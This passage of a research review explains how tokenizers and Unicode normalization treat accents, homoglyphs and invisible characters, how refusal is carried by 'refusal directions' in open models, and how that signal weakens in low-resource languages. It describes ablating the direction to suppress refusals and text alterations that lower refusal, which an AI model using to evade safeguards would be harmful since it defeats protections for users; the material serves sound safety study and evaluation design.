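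These choices can affect many models, because developers often reuse existing tokenizers. *A new lens on Tokenizer Quality* (2024) found only 13 distinct tokenizers among 58 models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. That count leaves out many commercial models whose licences restricted access to their tokenizers.

SentencePiece, a widely used tokenizer program from Google, applies NFKC by default. Kudo and Richardson (2018), in *SentencePiece*, explain that it uses a list of string replacements and always applies the longest match. For example, A followed by a circumflex and a grave accent becomes the single character Ầ. The program does not fully sort combining marks into the standard order that the Unicode algorithm requires. After normalization, Yorùbá ọ̀ might therefore still be encoded differently depending on whether its grave accent or its dot was typed first.

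Developers can also replace SentencePiece's default normalization rules. Gemma 2 and Phi-3 split text the way SentencePiece does, but Altıntaş and colleagues list neither as normalizing it. So knowing which program built a tokenizer is not enough to tell whether it will merge two encodings of a word.

### Whether other software follows the setting

People run the same open model in many programs, and each program needs its own implementation of the tokenizer. Kudo and Richardson anticipated this problem by storing SentencePiece's normalization rules inside the model file, so programs need no outside settings and a newer version of Unicode cannot change the result.

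Some programs don't always apply the setting. In a copy of *llama vocab* from May 2026, the function for Unigram tokenizers, such as XGLM's, normalizes text with the rules stored in the model file. The function for BERT-style tokenizers converts text to NFD. But the BPE function splits text into chunks and starts merging without any Unicode normalization. A user who runs Qwen 3 with this function may therefore send it decomposed letters that the developers' own tokenizer would have composed, unless another program normalizes the text first.

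Other software also normalizes text. The tokenizer documented in the code repository of Open Se Cura, an open-source Google project, applies a series of normalizers to text, including NFC, before splitting it. OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running models, includes prebuilt normalization tables that its developers can regenerate when SentencePiece changes.

Small differences in how programs handle text can cause errors. A GitHub bug report, *LLMEval crashing due to force unwrapping of optional in token decode*, describes a program written in Apple's Swift language that crashed while running a Gemma model. Gemma's vocabulary had two # tokens that differed only by an invisible character, and the program treated them as the same string and lost one. *Swift Transformers matches Hugging Face tokenizers byte-for-byte* (Cuenca, 2026) announces a release of Swift tokenizer software that matches the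 standard Hugging Face library on difficult cases, such as combined Korean characters and Japanese voicing marks.

An evaluation of decomposed text should name both the model and the program that ran it. Otherwise, two teams could test the same model on the same file and unknowingly give it different tokens.

### Tokens per word

Fertility is the average number of tokens that a tokenizer uses per word. For N words w₁ to w_N, with |τ(w)| standing for the number of tokens in word w, it is

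F = (|τ(w₁)| + |τ(w₂)| + … + |τ(w_N)|) / N.

The minimum is 1, when every word has its own token. Altıntaş and colleagues measured fertility on translations of the same sentences into five languages. These are some of their results:

| Tokenizer | English | Italian | Turkish | Farsi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM | 1.23 | 1.36 | 1.69 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 1.24 | 1.71 | 2.33 | 1.93 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.28 | 1.83 | 2.58 | 2.45 |
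| GPT-2 | 1.30 | 1.99 | 3.20 | 4.91 |
| ByT5 | 4.40 | 4.78 | 6.49 | 7.72 |

Some of the gap between languages comes from grammar, since one Turkish word can express what takes several words in English. Comparing whole sentences avoids this problem. GPT-2's tokenizer, which OpenAI built for English, uses 5.35 times as many tokens for a Farsi sentence as for its English translation, while GPT-4o's uses 1.55 times as many.

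Diacritics can raise the count a great deal. Gorman and Pinter tokenized one sentence in each of three languages, with and without its marks:

| Language | LLaMA | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 63 → 62 | 61 → 60 | 57 → 56 |
| Arabic | 62 → 28 | 47 → 12 | 77 → 26 |
| Hebrew | 98 → 42 | 58 → 20 | 42 → 17 |

The number before each arrow is for the sentence with marks. The marks barely change the token count in Spanish, but they multiply it by two to four in Arabic and Hebrew, partly because the tokenizers often separate a letter from the mark that follows it. Ordinary Arabic and Hebrew text mostly lacks these marks, so the lower numbers represent it better. mBERT's count of 12 for unmarked Arabic is misleadingly low because its tokenizer replaced three of the words with unknown tokens.

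Removing marks can even help a model if most of its training text lacked them. Gorman and Pinter describe research by Buhnila, who found that BioMistral, a medical language model, defined Romanian terms better when they were written without diacritics, as people often write them. Gorman and Pinter also tested MarianNMT, a translation system, with Russian stress marks, which ordinary Russian text omits. The system translated the word for "fall" correctly without the mark but as "grow" with it. It translated another verb correctly only with the mark. A model's training text may matter more here than how many tokens a word is split into.

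### Making tokenizers fairer

High fertility slows responses and costs users more money, because many services charge by the token. Foroutan and colleagues cite two 2023 studies, by Petrov and colleagues and by Ahia and colleagues, which found large differences between languages in cost, speed and how much text a model can take in at once. The differences remained even when each character or byte was its own token, because the same content takes different numbers of characters and bytes in different scripts.

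The same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others because BPE merges the most frequent pairs, which mostly come from the languages with the most training text. Foroutan and colleagues changed the rule for choosing merges. At each step, their method finds the language whose text is least compressed, picks the most frequent pair in that language, and applies the merge to all languages. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a sentence takes the same number of tokens in every language. With 30 languages and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the coefficient fell from 0.064 to 0.007. Total compression hardly changed, and average fertility rose slightly, from 3.99 to 4.08.

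To check whether the method hurts performance, they trained models with 3 billion parameters and tested them in 22 languages. They used two versions of the method that make half of the merges in the usual way. One version scored higher than ordinary BPE in 14 languages and lower in 6, mostly by less than the margin of error. Many of the models scored only a few points above random guessing, so this is weak evidence that fairer tokenizers don't hurt performance and even weaker evidence that they improve it. The experiment did not measure refusal.

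### What fertility reveals about safety

High fertility in a language means that the tokenizer cuts its text into small pieces. It often also means that the tokenizer's developers had little text in that language, and the model's safety training may have included little of it too. High fertility is therefore a useful hint about which languages to test first.

High fertility, meaning many tokens per word, does not show that a model misreads the text, let alone that it fails to refuse. Altıntaş and colleagues found no significant correlation between fertility and how well their models coped with altered text. ByT5 had the highest average fertility of the fourteen tokenizers, yet its model was more robust than nine of the others. Languages with high fertility also tend to have less training data of every kind, so a lower refusal rate in such a language could have several causes.

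To separate these causes, an experiment must change the tokens while keeping the text and the model the same. Some researchers have done this and found that changing the segmentation alone can weaken refusal. However, the number of tokens per word is a poor measure of how much tokenization affects safety.

### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers

Existing models differ in size and training data as well as in their tokenizers, so Altıntaş and colleagues trained their own. These models share an architecture, and each has about 1 billion parameters, not counting its token table. If a token appears in several models' vocabularies, it started with the same vector in each of them. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them English and 15 billion each of Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

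The test contains 4,941 multiple-choice items. The main part starts from 40 easy questions, such as the capital of France, which native speakers translated and then altered in ways that occur in real life. The score is the relative drop in accuracy,

drop = (accuracy on original text − accuracy on altered text) / accuracy on original text.

A fall from 80% to 60% is a drop of 0.25, and a negative drop means the model did better on the altered text. The table shows the average and range across the fourteen models.

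| Alteration | Language | Average drop | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | Chinese | −0.01 | −0.14 to 0.13 |
| Wrong accents | Italian | 0.10 | −0.02 to 0.30 |
| Homoglyphs | English | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.28 |
| English keyboard, such as s for ş | Turkish | 0.16 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Zero-width characters | Farsi | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.38 |
| Optional vowel marks added | Farsi | 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.60 |
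| Arabic keyboard | Farsi | 0.43 | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| Latin letters | Farsi | 0.55 | 0.40 to 0.68 |
| Styled letters, such as double-struck or circled | English | 0.59 | 0.09 to 0.67 |
| Latin letters without tone marks | Chinese | 0.60 | 0.46 to 0.67 |

A drop of 0.60 leaves the models close to guessing. They answered about 92% of the original Chinese questions correctly, so they got roughly 37% right in Pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese in Latin letters. Guessing among four options would give 25%.

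Some rows are more severe tests than others. For Pinyin, the researchers rewrote the whole question and all the answers, while a wrong accent changes a single letter. Pinyin is rare in training data, so its large drop may come from limited training on it rather than from the tokenizer. Tone marks seem to help, as the average drop was 0.49 when the Pinyin included them. The marks helped to distinguish words, even though they made the text less like ordinary typing.

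Normalization had its clearest effect on styled letters. XGLM's tokenizer uses NFKC to convert them to plain letters, and the model's drop was only 0.09, compared with 0.58 or more for the other thirteen models. NFKC didn't help with decorative accents on English words, where XGLM's drop was slightly larger than average (0.63 against 0.60). It also can't explain XGLM's good result on homoglyphs, because NFKC doesn't change Cyrillic letters, and Phi-3, which doesn't normalize at all, did equally well.

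TokenMonster was the most robust tokenizer overall, with an average drop of 0.17. It has only 32,000 tokens, and its developer trained it on English alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect it does well because it limits the number of ways it can tokenize the same word. For example, it uses the same token for *hello* with or without a space before the word. The model that uses it also had the lowest accuracy on the original questions, 76% compared with an average of 84%, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

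Models can misread altered text even when the tokenizer keeps the altered word whole. Changing "week" to "weak" in a question about how many days are in a week made six of the fourteen models answer wrongly, although each word has its own token.

### How much training can make up for the tokenizer

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer affects robustness more than a model's size or the amount of training does. Their best evidence comes from three models of different sizes with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer and the same training data. The average drop was 0.26 at both 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 0.22 at 7 billion.

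Their tests of existing models suggest a larger role for training. Their own model with the Qwen 3 tokenizer had an average drop of 0.26, compared with 0.11 for Qwen3-8B-Base, Alibaba's model with the same tokenizer. The drop went from 0.16 to −0.03 on English noise (which includes typos and homoglyphs) and from 0.57 to 0.30 on styled letters. Since the tokenizer is the same, something else must account for the improvement. Alibaba's model is larger and had much more training, and this comparison does not show which of the two helped. However, adding parameters alone seems to help little when the training data stays small, while a full commercial training run apparently teaches a model to read many of the odd token sequences its tokenizer produces.

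### Reading text one character at a time

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested more extreme fragmentation in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*. They bypassed the usual merges and gave models school maths problems with every character as a separate token, leaving the text itself unchanged.

| Model | Normal tokens | One token per character | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
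| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3% | 58.6% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 88.3% | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 69.6% | 0.16 |

The larger models performed almost as well on the altered text as on ordinary text. They answered without commenting on the strange tokens or trying to reassemble the words first, which suggests that they combined the letters internally.

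Extra characters did far more damage than broken tokens. To discourage cheating in online exams, the researchers added invisible characters that would confuse a chatbot if a student pasted in the exam text. With one after every visible character, Qwen3-30B's score fell from 95.6% to 57.5%, even when it could reason at length before answering. With three, it solved 2.2% of the problems. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell to 10.0% with just one. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a large model trained to reason before it answers, did best and still solved 70.6% with three. Altered text was harder to read when the problems were longer. Adding a long, irrelevant introduction lowered Qwen3-30B's score with one invisible character per letter from 57.5% to 22.3%, but didn't lower its score on clean text.

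Wrong merges can reduce accuracy more than no merges. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a visible A after each character, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 3.2%, lower than when they inserted two. The tokenizer had joined many of the A's to neighbouring letters, producing tokens that hid the original characters. When they forced every character to be its own token, accuracy was no longer lower with one A than with two.

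Qwen3-30B often began its answers by writing out a clean version of the problem. In its mode without long reasoning, it tried to do this in 67.3% of its answers to problems with one invisible character per letter, and those answers were more often correct. An instruction to remove the meaningless characters before answering raised its accuracy in that mode from 43.4% to 66.0%. The model wrote the clean text in whole words rather than letter by letter, and the researchers infer that it understood much of the text before rewriting it.

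### Why the two studies differ

The large drops that Altıntaş and colleagues report are compatible with the small ones in the single-character test because the two studies changed different things. Single-character tokens preserve every letter, so the model only has to combine them. Most of the alterations in Altıntaş and colleagues' multiple-choice test replace, add or remove characters, so the model must also interpret any new characters. Pinyin without tone marks also loses some of the original information.

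The models also differ in size. Those trained by Altıntaş and colleagues have about 1 billion parameters, and the two smallest Qwen models lost between a third and three fifths of their accuracy even when every letter was intact. The answer format probably widens the gap. A model could write out its working and correct the text as it went in the maths test, but not in the multiple-choice test, where a program compared the probabilities the model assigned to each option.

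Neither study tested the leading models of 2026, which may well read altered text better. Many refusal experiments use small open models, which could plausibly fail to refuse a romanized or heavily styled request because they misread it. Misreading is a much less plausible explanation when a larger model receives the original characters and the tokenizer only splits them into more pieces.

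## How refusal is triggered inside a model

A model can read a harmful request correctly and still not refuse it. To see why, researchers examine the numbers a model computes between receiving a request and writing its response. In the open models they have studied, a few patterns in these numbers largely control refusal, and these patterns tend to be weaker when the request is in a language with little training data.

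### The refusal direction

A model passes the vector for each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The vector at any stage is called an activation and contains thousands of numbers. Chat software puts a few fixed tokens after the user's text to mark where the message ends and the response begins. The activations at these last tokens can contain information from the whole request.

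Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared these activations for harmful and harmless requests. Let h(x) be the activation for request x at one chosen layer and token. With n harmful and m harmless requests, the refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = (1/n) Σ h(x) over harmful x − (1/m) Σ h(x) over harmless x.

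A request's score measures how far its activation lies along that direction:

s(x) = h(x) · r / |r|.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. If the harmless average is (1, 2) and the harmful average is (9, 2), then r is (8, 0) and the score is the first number. A request with activation (7, 3) scores 7, which is closer to the harmful average of 9 than to the harmless average of 1.

Arditi and colleagues used 128 requests of each kind. They computed a candidate direction for every layer and each of the last few tokens, then kept the one that affected refusal most and other behaviour least. They did this separately for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

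A difference between averages doesn't prove that the direction has anything to do with refusal. The harmful requests came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from a general collection of instructions, so the two sets also differ in topic and vocabulary. Arditi and colleagues therefore ran two laboratory tests:

- Removal. They cancelled the part of the activations that lies along r while the model was running. Models that normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer.
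- Addition. They added r to the activations for 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

The tests show that the direction causally influences refusal. They don't identify which features of a request raise its score along that direction, or rule out that other parts of the model also contribute to refusal.

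### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, replaced the averaging with a search. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding it caused refusals, removing it prevented them, and responses to harmless requests stayed the same. They found regions of directions that work. Each region is a cone containing every combination λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N of perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. They also found separate directions that keep working when researchers interfere with the others.

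Removing the averaged direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, from 61.1% to 52.8%. Removing the direction found by the search lowered it only to 56.7%. Averaging apparently captures more information unrelated to refusal than the search does.

Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety, such as missing information or a task they cannot perform. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 groups of such requests and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions are related but clearly different.

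However, adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Removing a direction was more selective. Without the safety direction, the model nearly stopped refusing on safety grounds, but it still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests it should decline for other reasons.

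A single direction is useful for measuring safety refusals but does not fully describe them. Strengthening it alone would be a poor defence, because the model would also refuse more harmless requests.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

The refusal direction might represent the harm in a request, or only the model's tendency to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent the two separately. They compared activations at the last token of the user's text with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed tokens that follow the user's text.

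Harmful requests that the model mistakenly answered had activations like those of refused harmful requests at the end of the user's text, but like those of answered harmless requests at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. Activations at the end of the user's text therefore mostly tracked harm, and those at the end of the prompt mostly tracked refusal.

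A longer write-up of the work considers the objection that activations at the end of the prompt may also track harm, and that the model may have misjudged these requests. Checking whether the model refuses can't settle this, because adding either direction to a harmless request makes it refuse.

Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. The model answered "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

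The unchanged "No" is weak evidence on its own, since a direction that makes refusal-like words more likely would make "No" more likely anyway. An example with a harmful request in Zhao and colleagues' conference slides is stronger evidence. The model first answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed this to "No", which denies that the request is harmful. A direction that represented harm should have made "Certainly" more likely.

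In Llama 2 the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. *HARC* (2026), a paper on a training method that links the two signals, also found them separable. Separable signals can still be correlated, however. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) cites a finding by Karne that guard models and internal monitors flag refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times more often than answered ones. Karne attributes this to explicit wording, which makes both a flag and a refusal more likely.

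### A missing signal or a weak one

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) describes a model as refusing when s(x) is greater than a threshold τ. In this account, the model can fail to refuse a harmful request in two ways.

- Missing signal. The model doesn't represent the request as harmful, so its score is no higher than a harmless request's.
- Weak signal. The request scores higher than harmless ones but stays below τ.

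In the two-number illustration, harmless English requests average 1 and harmful ones average 9. Suppose τ is 5. If both kinds average about 1 in another language, the signal is missing. If harmless requests in that language average 0 and harmful ones average 4, the signal is weak, and the model will answer most of the harmful requests even though they score clearly higher than harmless ones.

A measure called AUC can distinguish these cases, which refusal rates can't. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores are no better than guessing, and 1 means every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one. AUC doesn't depend on the refusal threshold, so it can be 1 even if the model refuses nothing.

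A high AUC shows that a simple calculation can recover harmfulness from the activations, but not that the model understands the harm. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors* also cites an argument by Li and colleagues that a difference of averages at the end of the user's text may reflect only which words appear. A score that reacts to alarming words could separate harmful from harmless requests quite well.

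### Refusal in languages with little training data

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) machine-translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 languages. Removing the English refusal direction greatly reduced refusal in all of them. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests worked about as well, which suggests that refusal relies on much the same internal mechanism in different languages.

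They blamed the remaining failures on poor separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when two groups are compact and far apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yorùbá. Yorùbá scored higher than German, but the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yorùbá and only 3.5% in German. Separation by this measure therefore can't explain the whole difference in compliance.

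Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, extended the dataset to 23 languages. They classified the languages by share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, as high-resource (above 1%), medium-resource (0.1 to 1%) or low-resource (below 0.1%). The table shows how many harmful requests each model refused.

| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
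|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

The models refused only about 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so in most cases they still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. The clearest exceptions were from Qwen2.5-7B, which refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones in Yorùbá, and slightly more harmless requests than harmful ones in Amharic.

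Aziz and colleagues counted the other 56.1% of harmful requests in low-resource languages as not refused, but not all of these requests received harmful help. They used another model to label the responses and told it to count garbled, irrelevant or wrong-language text as a non-refusal, so some of the non-refusals may be failures to understand the request. People who checked 600 of the labels agreed with 92.5% of them, and most of the errors were responses wrongly counted as refusals.

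Aziz and colleagues tested whether the signal was missing or weak, and their results fit a weak signal. They computed one direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in all 23 languages. AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in the rest, including some in which the model rarely refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average. Adding the direction restored many refusals, though it had to be added more strongly in low-resource languages.

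They then built a fix that uses a small classifier to label each request as harmful or harmless from the model's activations. It adds the refusal direction if the request is labeled harmful and removes it if not. They set the classifier's threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. Refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusal of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%.

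The remaining failures differed by model. In Gemma, 93.7% of them were requests that the classifier had labelled harmless. In Qwen, 67.8% were requests that the classifier had correctly labelled harmful, but the model still did not refuse after the program added the direction. A weak signal alone can't easily explain those cases. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its evidence, which shows that harmfulness is usually decodable but not that every failure comes from a weak signal.

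Ifebi and colleagues also found that harmfulness could be decoded in most languages. For each language, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same structure and length, which makes it harder for the probe to succeed using topic or style alone, though single words could still distinguish the two. AUC was at least 0.85 for all but the lowest-resource group of languages, and in the later layers it fell close to chance for Yorùbá and Zulu. Aziz and colleagues took their scores from middle layers, which may be why their results for Yorùbá look better.

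### A much weaker signal in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a gloomier conclusion. They created LoDNA, a set of harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations and also wrote versions adapted to local culture. For each language ℓ, the researchers computed a difference of averages r_ℓ and measured how much of the English direction it retained:

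retained = (r_ℓ · r_English) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%.

This is the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests in language ℓ, as a percentage of the gap in English. In the illustration, the English gap is 8, so a language with averages of 0 and 0.8 retains 10% of it.

For the literal translations, the figure was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of language and model, and negative in six. The exception was Swahili in Llama 3.1 8B, at 27%. The culturally adapted versions gave similar results.

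A low positive figure can occur with a high AUC, because even a small gap separates harmful requests from harmless ones if scores within each group vary very little. A negative figure is harder to reconcile with a high AUC, because it means that harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones. Both studies tested Amharic on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Aziz and colleagues found AUCs well above chance, while Oppong and colleagues found negative figures.

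Differences in method probably account for much of this. Aziz and colleagues translated the same harmless requests into every language, while Oppong and colleagues took theirs from unrelated datasets, such as a collection of parallel English and Twi sentences for Twi. Oppong and colleagues' difference of averages therefore also includes differences in style and subject between datasets, which vary by language.

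Oppong and colleagues also took their figures from layer 16 in every model, whereas Aziz and colleagues found that removing the direction worked best at layer 10 in Llama and layer 15 in Qwen. The choice of layer could matter for Llama but probably explains little in Qwen. Oppong and colleagues did not add or remove the direction, so their evidence is correlational. They also warn that the tokenizers may distort the activations by breaking Amharic into so many pieces.

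The responses suggest that poor comprehension was part of the problem. Qwen's response to one Twi request was in French and described the request as seemingly in Wolof. Oppong and colleagues present a Swahili response from Mistral as a case where the model clearly understood a harmful request and complied, but their note beside the example records only limited understanding.

### Uneven transfer between languages

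Yorùbá was the only clearly low-resource language in the 2025 study by Wang and colleagues. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) applied their method to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. Before any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

These high starting rates make removal hard to judge. If a model already complies with 92% of requests, removing a direction can raise the rate by at most 8 points. Ivanova therefore calculated the share of the remaining refusals that disappeared:

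Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before).

A value of 1 means every remaining refusal disappeared, and a negative value means refusals increased. The table shows Δ for each pair of languages, calculated from Ivanova's compliance rates.

| Source of the direction | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
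| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The English direction affected all four languages, but the Bashkir and Tajik directions did not reduce refusal in their own languages. Ivanova concludes that languages in which the model rarely refuses do not yield a direction that reliably controls refusal in any language. That conclusion is slightly too strong for Tajik, whose direction eliminated 63% of the remaining refusals in Belarusian. The figures in the Bashkir and Tajik columns rest on few cases, because the model refused only about 70 of 572 requests in Bashkir and 46 in Tajik to begin with.

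A failed transfer doesn't prove that a language has no refusal signal. Ivanova took activations from layer 30, but the Bashkir direction most resembled the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at layers 20 to 25. A study that uses one fixed layer for every language, as Oppong and colleagues did for their main figures, could miss a signal at another layer.

Adding the English direction lowered compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Aziz and colleagues similarly found that strengthening the signal restores many refusals in low-resource languages, but far from all. The studies also found that the English signal is usually weaker in these languages. They differ on how much of it survives, and because they used different layers, datasets and measures, their results cannot establish whether the signal is missing or merely weak in any particular language.

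### Why languages are only a rough guide to spelling

Models usually have little ordinary text and little safety training in a low-resource language, so a weak refusal signal there can have several causes. An English request with a few Cyrillic letters is still in the language with the most training data of both kinds. If its score falls, the unusual tokens are the more likely cause, but the language studies did not isolate the effect of such tokens.

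Some encoding changes cannot affect refusal. If a tokenizer applies NFC, it converts both encodings of *világ* to the same tokens, so the activations are identical. Other changes may weaken refusal more than translation does. Ifebi and colleagues attribute failures in low-resource languages mainly to a weak signal, but failures on romanized text to a missing signal.

Translation also adds errors. Ivanova, who knows Russian and Turkish but not Bashkir, checked the Bashkir translations. If a translation loses the harmful part of a request, answering it is not a safety failure. Removing an accent or changing an encoding doesn't risk mistranslation, although a missing accent can make a word ambiguous.

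The methods apply to spelling changes better than the results do. Researchers can compute s(x) for a plain request and s(T(x)) for the altered version in the same model, check whether the score falls, and test whether adding the direction restores refusal. This requires access to the model's activations, so outside researchers can generally do it only with open models. The language studies all used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

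## Measuring refusal, with look-alike and invisible characters as the test case

Researchers can test refusal from the outside by sending a model the same request in plain and altered form and comparing the responses. Many studies summarize the results as a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. This number can mislead on altered text, because a model that doesn't refuse may have given harmful help, answered a different question or written nonsense.

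Look-alike and invisible characters are a good test case because a person can usually still read the request, so a change in the model's response can't be explained by lost meaning.

### How nonsense can count as safe or unsafe

In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of how the form of a request affects refusal. They assembled 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 topics, and rewrote each in 20 ways, including misspellings, questions, translations and ciphers. They labelled a response "fulfilment" if it gave substantial help with the request and "refusal" otherwise, even if the response was nonsense.

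The ciphers and character codes lowered fulfilment by roughly 15 to 68 percentage points in seven of the eight models, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the models failing to understand the text. GPT-4o could apparently read more of it, and its fulfilment rose by 12 and 16 points on two of the four encodings. Translation into Malayalam also had mixed effects. Fulfilment rose by 55 points in Gemma 7B and fell by 58 points in Mistral 7B, which therefore looks safest by this measure in a language it can barely use. Misspellings, the rewriting most similar to a small change of characters, changed fulfilment by between −2 and +12 points. All eight models are now old.

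Studies that count only refusals make the opposite error by treating every other response as a successful bypass. In tests by Maddula, Mistral 7B answered one encoded harmful request with a recipe for tomato sauce. Under SORRY-Bench's rule, that recipe would count as a refusal, but a study that counts only refusals would record it as a successful bypass.

### Labels for more than two outcomes

Maddula's Quad-State rubric avoids both errors by using four labels. Harmful compliance means that the model understood the request and gave usable help, even if it began with a warning. A safe response means that it understood and gave no such help. Comprehension failure means that it misread the request. The last label, indeterminate, is for responses that are empty, garbled or otherwise impossible to classify. Bin Safi also uses four labels but divides the responses differently:

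| Response to a harmful request | Xie and colleagues | Maddula | Bin Safi |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear refusal | Refusal | Safe response | Refusal |
| A warning about the danger, with no usable help | Refusal | Safe response | On topic |
| Usable harmful help | Fulfilment | Harmful compliance | On topic |
| A recipe for tomato sauce | Refusal | Comprehension failure | Off topic |
| Garbled text | Refusal | Indeterminate | Unusable |

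On-topic responses include both harmless warnings and real help, so Bin Safi had a second model check them for specific, usable harmful content. It found such content in 116 of the 548 responses. Counting every on-topic response as harmful would have overstated the number of harmful ones almost fivefold.

Maddula's "safe response" includes short refusals such as "I can't help with that", which don't show whether the model understood the request or rejected it because the text looked odd. Testing the model on harmless requests written in the same way can help distinguish the two.

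### The steps of a sound test

A test that avoids these problems could work as follows:

1. Pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic.
2. Apply the same alteration to both and change nothing else, so that each pair exists in plain and altered form.
3. Send the plain versions more than once, to learn how often the outcome changes by chance.
4. Give the model room to finish its response, and state the length limit.
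5. Label each response with one of several outcomes, and have fluent speakers of the language check a sample from every form of the text.
6. Compare the plain and altered outcomes request by request, and count changes in both directions.

A tight limit on response length can cut off the harmful part of a response, because a model may open with a disclaimer and then help. Bin Safi stopped most responses at 96 tokens and checked others at 256, and cites a finding that the limit alone can change measured attack success by up to 30 points. Length settings can also produce blank responses. When Maddula ran a sixth model, GPT-OSS 20B, 490 of its 2,100 responses were empty. All 490 came from a part of the run with different generation settings, and the 46 prompts that Maddula repeated without a length limit all produced text. Maddula therefore left this model out of the main results.

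### Checking the judge

Large studies rely on another language model, called a judge, to label responses. Researchers compare its labels with human ones using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both labellers chose at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In a random sample of 100 responses, Maddula's judging system and a human annotator agreed on 93. Most responses were safe, so chance would give about 52% agreement, and κ = (0.93 − 0.519) / (1 − 0.519) = 0.85.

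That is a good score overall, but judges make more mistakes on strange text. On 25 further responses to the most heavily altered requests, the judge and the annotator agreed on only 15. In the most common disagreement, the judge labeled a response a comprehension failure and the annotator labeled it safe, so the study may overstate how often models misread those requests. The judge also reported high confidence in every label the annotator checked, including the wrong ones.

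Agreement also varies by language. Bin Safi compared a judge with native speakers of Arabic and Hindi and a fluent speaker of English. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.88 for Arabic and English, each in standard and rewritten form, but only 0.59 to 0.70 for Hindi. A judge validated only in English could therefore make responses in another language look safer or less safe than they are.

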